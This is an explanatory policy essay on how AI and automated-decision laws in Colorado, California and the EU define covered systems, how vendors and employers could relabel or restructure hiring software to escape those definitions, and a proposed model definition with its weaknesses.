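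Some of the people the ABC test was meant to protect did not welcome it. In December 2019 Vox Media said it would end its contracts with about 200 freelancers in California, many of whom wrote part-time for its sports sites. Under AB 5, the test applied to freelance writers who sold more than 35 pieces a year to one publication. In 2020 the legislature removed that limit and exempted musicians and others, as it had already exempted doctors, lawyers and estate agents. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies had the most at stake and found the presumption hard to evade, so they spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt their drivers. Voters approved it that November, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

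Exclusions also tend to make a definition depend on product names again. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* unconditionally excludes databases and calculators from its definition of automated decision-making technology, but it excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning. The spreadsheet exclusion is better drafted because a vendor that adds a ranking model to its spreadsheet loses the exclusion, while one that adds the same model to its database can at least argue that it still sells a database.

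### "Any of" instead of "all of"

Suppose a law lists three capabilities of an agent, and a vendor could remove them from its system for $10,000 (network access), $250,000 (permission to make payments) and $400,000 (the ability to plan several steps). If the law covers only systems with all three, the vendor can escape it by removing network access for $10,000. If the law covers systems with at least two, the vendor has to remove the two cheapest, for $260,000. If any one is enough, the vendor has to remove all three, for $660,000. The June text of California's SB 1106 covered only systems that met every item on its list, so a vendor could escape it by removing the cheapest one.

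Colorado's definition of a developer includes anyone who makes a component that is "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" for use in a covered system. Any one of these is enough, so a company that removes hiring from its advertisements may still meet the definition through its contracts or configuration files.

The drawback is that each item on an "any of" list has to justify the duties by itself. "Can use external tools" is a poor choice because it covers a weather app that looks up a forecast. "Can refuse an insurance claim" is specific enough. If a legislature turns an "all of" list into an "any of" list without rewriting the items, the law will usually cover far too much.

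### Duties that rise in steps

Dividing duties into small steps leaves companies with less to gain from gaming each boundary, as in the earlier model. The steps don't have to follow levels of autonomy, which are hard to measure. Colorado's steps depend mostly on what happens to the person. Before using a covered system, a company only has to give people notice, and Zweifel-Keegan explains that a prominent public notice is enough. The company must explain a decision and offer a review only if the decision goes against someone, and it must offer the review only to the extent commercially reasonable.

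Events like these are hard to redescribe, since an applicant knows whether the employer offered an interview. The lower steps also require little of companies. Fisher Phillips notes that the legislature dropped the impact assessments and risk management programmes that the 2024 law would have required. Companies therefore have less to gain by denying that they are covered.

However, the people affected are protected mostly after the harm, and a faulty system could reject thousands of applicants before one of them asks for a review. The last step can also be large enough to bring back the incentive to relabel. Under the August draft rules, an employer would have had to delay the adverse outcome during a review where possible, and Fisher Phillips calculated that one request could hold a vacancy open for roughly two months. An employer that wanted to avoid that delay would have had a strong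 reason to argue that its software never influenced the decision.

### Holding a company to its own marketing

Under American tax law since 1992, a company that calls a security debt when issuing it must generally treat it as debt, but the tax authority may still decide that it is equity. Under a similar rule for AI, a vendor that advertised an "autonomous agent" could not tell the regulator that it sold a simple assistant, but the regulator could still classify an "assistant" as an agent if the evidence supported this. Such a rule would give a legal basis to the idea that a vendor should describe its product the same way to every audience.

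Under Colorado's law, a developer owes its customers documentation only if the technology was marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to influence the decisions the law covers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* adds that developers are not liable when a customer uses the technology in a way they did not intend, advertise or contract for. This is fair to a vendor whose customer does something unexpected, but it also rewards a vendor that expects the use and avoids mentioning it.

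A one-way rule could impose audits on a harmless product whose maker had exaggerated. A two-person company that sells an appointment reminder as an "autonomous agent" has probably misled its customers, but auditing the reminder would not help them. The law could let the company avoid the audits by proving that its advertisement was false. It would then face a penalty for false advertising, so few companies would use this defence unless the audits were very expensive.

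### Leaving the details to a regulator

A legislature can define a category broadly and let an agency work out the details. Colorado's statute allowed its Attorney General to clarify "materially influence" with "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators", as the Colorado Department of Law noted when it proposed its two standards. The Attorney General adopted rules about six months after the governor signed the law, faster than most legislatures could amend a definition.

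When the California Privacy Protection Agency revised its definition of automated decision-making technology, some commenters wanted it to put the term "AI" back, and others complained that the definition was still too broad. The agency disagreed with both groups in *FSOR Appendix B*, a record of its replies, explaining that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition, including technology that uses AI. A vendor would therefore gain nothing under these rules by denying that its product is AI.

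But delegation gives companies a second chance to weaken a law. Colorado's interim draft adopted the standard that business groups preferred, and an EPIC lawyer testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". Businesses complained too. Crenshaw objected that the final rules would appear only shortly before the law took effect, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The Department had replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but it gave no examples and did not bind itself to that policy, so employers could not plan much around it.

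Courts may also reject an agency's definition. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), US federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, although they still respect an express grant of power to define a term. State courts follow their own rules on deference. A legislature that wants an agency's definition to survive a lawsuit should therefore explicitly authorize the agency to write one.

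### Rules, standards and harmless products

Businesses often object that functional definitions are vague, and that the vagueness discourages companies from launching harmless products. CCIA told Colorado's regulators that the law's ambiguities could chill innovation and disrupt routine employment decisions. The claim that vagueness deters harmless products is hard to test, because products that companies decide not to launch usually leave no public record, but it is plausible, particularly for small companies that can't afford much legal advice.

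Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) helps to work out when vagueness is worth its drawbacks. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, the lawmaker decides what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret each time somebody applies them. Kaplow concludes that rules are generally better for behaviour that occurs often and in similar forms, and standards for behaviour that is rare or varied.

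Suppose a precise rule on AI would cost $5 million to research and write, and each company would spend $1,000 finding out whether the rule covers it. A standard would cost $500,000 to write, but each company would spend $10,000 applying it. The rule is cheaper overall once more than 500 companies need an answer. Thousands of employers use hiring software in similar ways, so a rule would suit them. A standard might be better for an agent that negotiates water rights for a handful of farms.

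Kaplow's distinction also shows that a functional test doesn't have to be vague. It can be a precise rule, such as "pays claims above $2,000 without a clerk's approval", or a standard, such as "materially influences a decision". A company can game a precise rule by stopping just short of it, for example by splitting a $3,000 claim into two payments of $1,500. Tax law deals with this by backing many of its rules with a general standard against abuse, and an AI law could do the same. Most companies would then need to know only the rule, while those trying to exploit its wording would face the uncertainty of the standard.

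In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because even careful ones soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They criticise California's 2018 law on online bots for defining "bot" so broadly that a person using a smartphone might qualify. They advise regulating behaviour rather than types of machine ("verbs, not nouns") wherever possible. Where the law must identify robots, they prefer courts to do so case by case, using functional criteria. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and keep it short-lived.

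Casey and Lemley support the objection that definitions cover harmless products, but they would not replace functional standards with lists of product names. Their advice works well for a rule such as "do not reject an applicant without reading the application", which applies whether an employer uses an agent, a spreadsheet or a coin toss. It works less well for duties that a vendor must meet before it has any customers, such as testing a product for bias, because the vendor can only know which products to test if the law defines them.

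Safe harbours can reduce the uncertainty. A regulator could announce that an employer is outside the rules if a trained recruiter opens every application and spends at least two minutes on it. Careful employers would then know whether the rules applied to them. Others might program their software to keep each file open for two minutes while the recruiter did something else, so the regulator should be able to withdraw the safe harbour from anyone who only imitates the conduct it describes.

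Advance rulings are another remedy. A manufacturer unsure whether its product is a medical device can ask the FDA how it would classify the product, and the statute gives the agency 60 days to answer. The IRS also issues private rulings, which generally bind it only toward the taxpayer who asked, and only if that taxpayer described the facts accurately. A ruling on an AI agent would also need to depend on an accurate description, because otherwise the vendor could relabel its product in the request. Sixty days is a long time for software that changes every week, so the vendor could ask about a set of permissions instead of a particular version. The ruling would then remain valid until the permissions changed.

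### One hiring agent under five laws

Suppose an employer with offices in California, Colorado and the EU receives 87 applications for a job. The employer uses an agent that logs in to the applicant database, decides which documents to open, and revises its ranking as it reads. The agent recommends ten people for interview. A recruiter glances at the ten names and clicks "approve" without opening any applications. The agent then emails rejections to the other 77.

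The numbers come from an example in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules. In it, the employer's software used a consumer report, a kind of background report that federal law regulates, and the employer could adapt the rejection notice that federal law already required. Fisher Phillips warns employers not to count on having such a notice to adapt, because many vendors of AI assessments deny that they are consumer reporting agencies. So a dispute over a label in an older law can affect what applicants are told about AI.

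The vendor now considers five changes. It could rename the agent an "assistant", add a second approval click, or remove the agent's network access and have ordinary programs fetch the applications and send the emails. It could also forbid hiring use in its terms, or split the agent into one product that ranks and another that handles the database and the emails. The table shows how each change, made alone, would probably affect coverage. SB 1106 never became law, and the EU's duties for hiring systems don't begin until December 2027.

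| | SB 1106 (July text) | Colorado's presumption | California's ADMT rules | GDPR Article 22 | EU Annex III | Risk to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Covered | Presumed covered | Covered | Probably covered | High-risk | Unfair rejection that nobody notices |
| Renamed "assistant" | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | Same |
| Second approval click | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | Same, unless someone reads the files |
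| No network access | Open to dispute | No change | No change | No change | No change | Same risk of unfair rejection, lower risk of data leaks |
| Hiring forbidden in terms | No change | Vendor may escape its duties, employer does not | No change | No change | Duties may move to the employer | Same, if the employer ignores the terms |
| Split into two products | Open to dispute | Ranking product still covered | No change | No change | Ranking product still high-risk | Same, but errors are harder to trace |

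Only four of the 25 combinations might help a company escape duties on the ranking, and none makes an unfair rejection less likely. Two of them involve SB 1106, the only one of the five to define agents. Removing network access would let the vendor invoke the bill's exclusion. Splitting the product would let the vendor argue that the ranking product does not act in the world and that the other product does not plan. The June text counted capabilities an agent had together with other agents, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved a text in July that dropped those words, so a regulator would have to argue that the two products still form one system.

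The other two depend on the terms of service. In the EU, a ban on using the agent for hiring would have to match the vendor's other materials, under the Commission's draft guidelines. If it did, an employer that used the agent for hiring anyway would take on the provider's duties. In Colorado, the employer would remain covered, because coverage depends on how it uses the software. But the vendor might no longer owe the employer documentation if the vendor's marketing, contracts and configuration also excluded hiring.

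An employer has to tell a rejected applicant about the software and its data only to the extent that it receives the information from a developer complying with the law, so the applicant may learn less if the developer has no duties under that law. The August draft dealt with part of this problem. Under it, an employer would break its own disclosure duty if it couldn't explain how the software influenced a decision. Fisher Phillips concluded that employers would be unable to use tools whose vendors couldn't explain individual results. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a clause in the vendor's contract is void if it protects a company from the consequences of its own discrimination.

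The second click is the change most likely to tempt employers in California. Law firms such as Ogletree Deakins describe human involvement as an exception that lets employers avoid the duties. But two people who click without reading don't meet the state's test for human involvement any better than one does. They may be less careful if each assumes the other has checked.

An employer could make the same idea more convincing by having the recruiter read the ten recommended applications thoroughly. It could then show a regulator detailed notes from a real review. But the recruiter still wouldn't have reviewed the 77 rejected applicants, so the regulator should ask for the notes on them.

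Having the recruiter read all 87 applications would be a redesign, and at four minutes each it would take almost six hours. If the recruiter also analysed the ranking and could depart from it, the employer would probably fall outside California's rules and Article 22, and would have good evidence to rebut Colorado's presumption. The agent would still be high-risk under Annex III and covered by the July text. Applicants would be better off, although a recruiter who saw the ranking first might read the top-ranked applications more favourably.

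Coverage doesn't bring the same benefits everywhere either. California's rules exclude non-profits and smaller businesses, according to Littler. Zweifel-Keegan notes that even a covered employer need not let applicants opt out if it uses the software solely to assess their ability to do the job and the software does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer could therefore accept the California label and take on a fairly modest burden.

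### A model definition and its weaknesses

The following definition combines most of these tools. It is an illustration and does not come from any statute.

> An automated system is a "covered agent" if it can do any of the following without a person deciding each case: (a) refuse, end or reduce someone's job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits, or choose who is considered for them; (b) spend or transfer another person's money; or (c) delete or alter records that other people rely on. A person decides a case only if that person examines the underlying evidence, has enough time to do so, and is free to disagree with the system. The vendor is responsible for anything its customers can set the system to do, and the customer is responsible for how it has set the system. Products that work together count as one system. No name, disclaimer or term of use takes a system outside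 this definition. If a vendor advertises an ability listed in (a) to (c), the agency will presume that the system has it. A company that says its system is not covered must prove it. The agency may publish safe harbours, and must answer a written request for a classification within 60 days.

None of the vendor's five changes would take the hiring agent outside this definition. Having the recruiter read every application would end the employer's duties, but the vendor would keep its own unless it also stopped customers from switching that review off. The insurer would come under the definition as soon as its administrator turned off the approval rule, whatever label the vendor used for the software in its compliance file.

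A company that wanted to avoid the definition would probably start with the word "refuse". An insurer could program its agent to keep asking for one more document until the policyholder gave up, so that nobody refused, ended or reduced anything. Adding "delay" to the list would cover this tactic, but it would also cover every system that puts people in a queue.

Paragraph 2 also has a gap. The employer could give its recruiter a folder of "underlying evidence" chosen by another model that left out whatever counted in a rejected applicant's favour. The recruiter would read real documents, take plenty of time and agree with the ranking. An inspector would notice only by comparing the folder with the full application.

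The list also omits some of the worst things an agent could do. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers and copied patient files without altering them would not meet paragraph 1. A legislature could add unauthorised access to the list, but it would then have to specify how a company that sells security testing should prove its agent is not covered.

The definition is also too broad. It applies to "automated systems" and not just AI, so that no vendor can escape it by calling its product a rules engine. But it then covers a bank's standing order for monthly rent, which transfers another person's money without anyone deciding on each payment. It also covers a program that clears old files from a shared drive, which deletes records that other people may rely on, though neither system needs an AI law. Limiting the definition to systems that learn from data would exclude both, but vendors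 would then argue about what counts as learning.

Vendors of general-purpose agents would object most strongly to paragraph 3. A customer can connect almost any such agent to a payments system, so almost every vendor would be covered even if its customers only summarised meetings. A vendor could avoid being covered by blocking those connections, but responsible customers would then lose a useful product. The burden of proof would make this worse for small companies, which would have to show what their software cannot do.

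How much this breadth matters depends on the duties attached to the definition. If covered companies only had to register and keep logs, a bank could register its standing orders in one entry at little cost. If they had to pay for an annual audit, the agency would need to create a safe harbour for standing orders, and probably several hundred others, before the law took effect.
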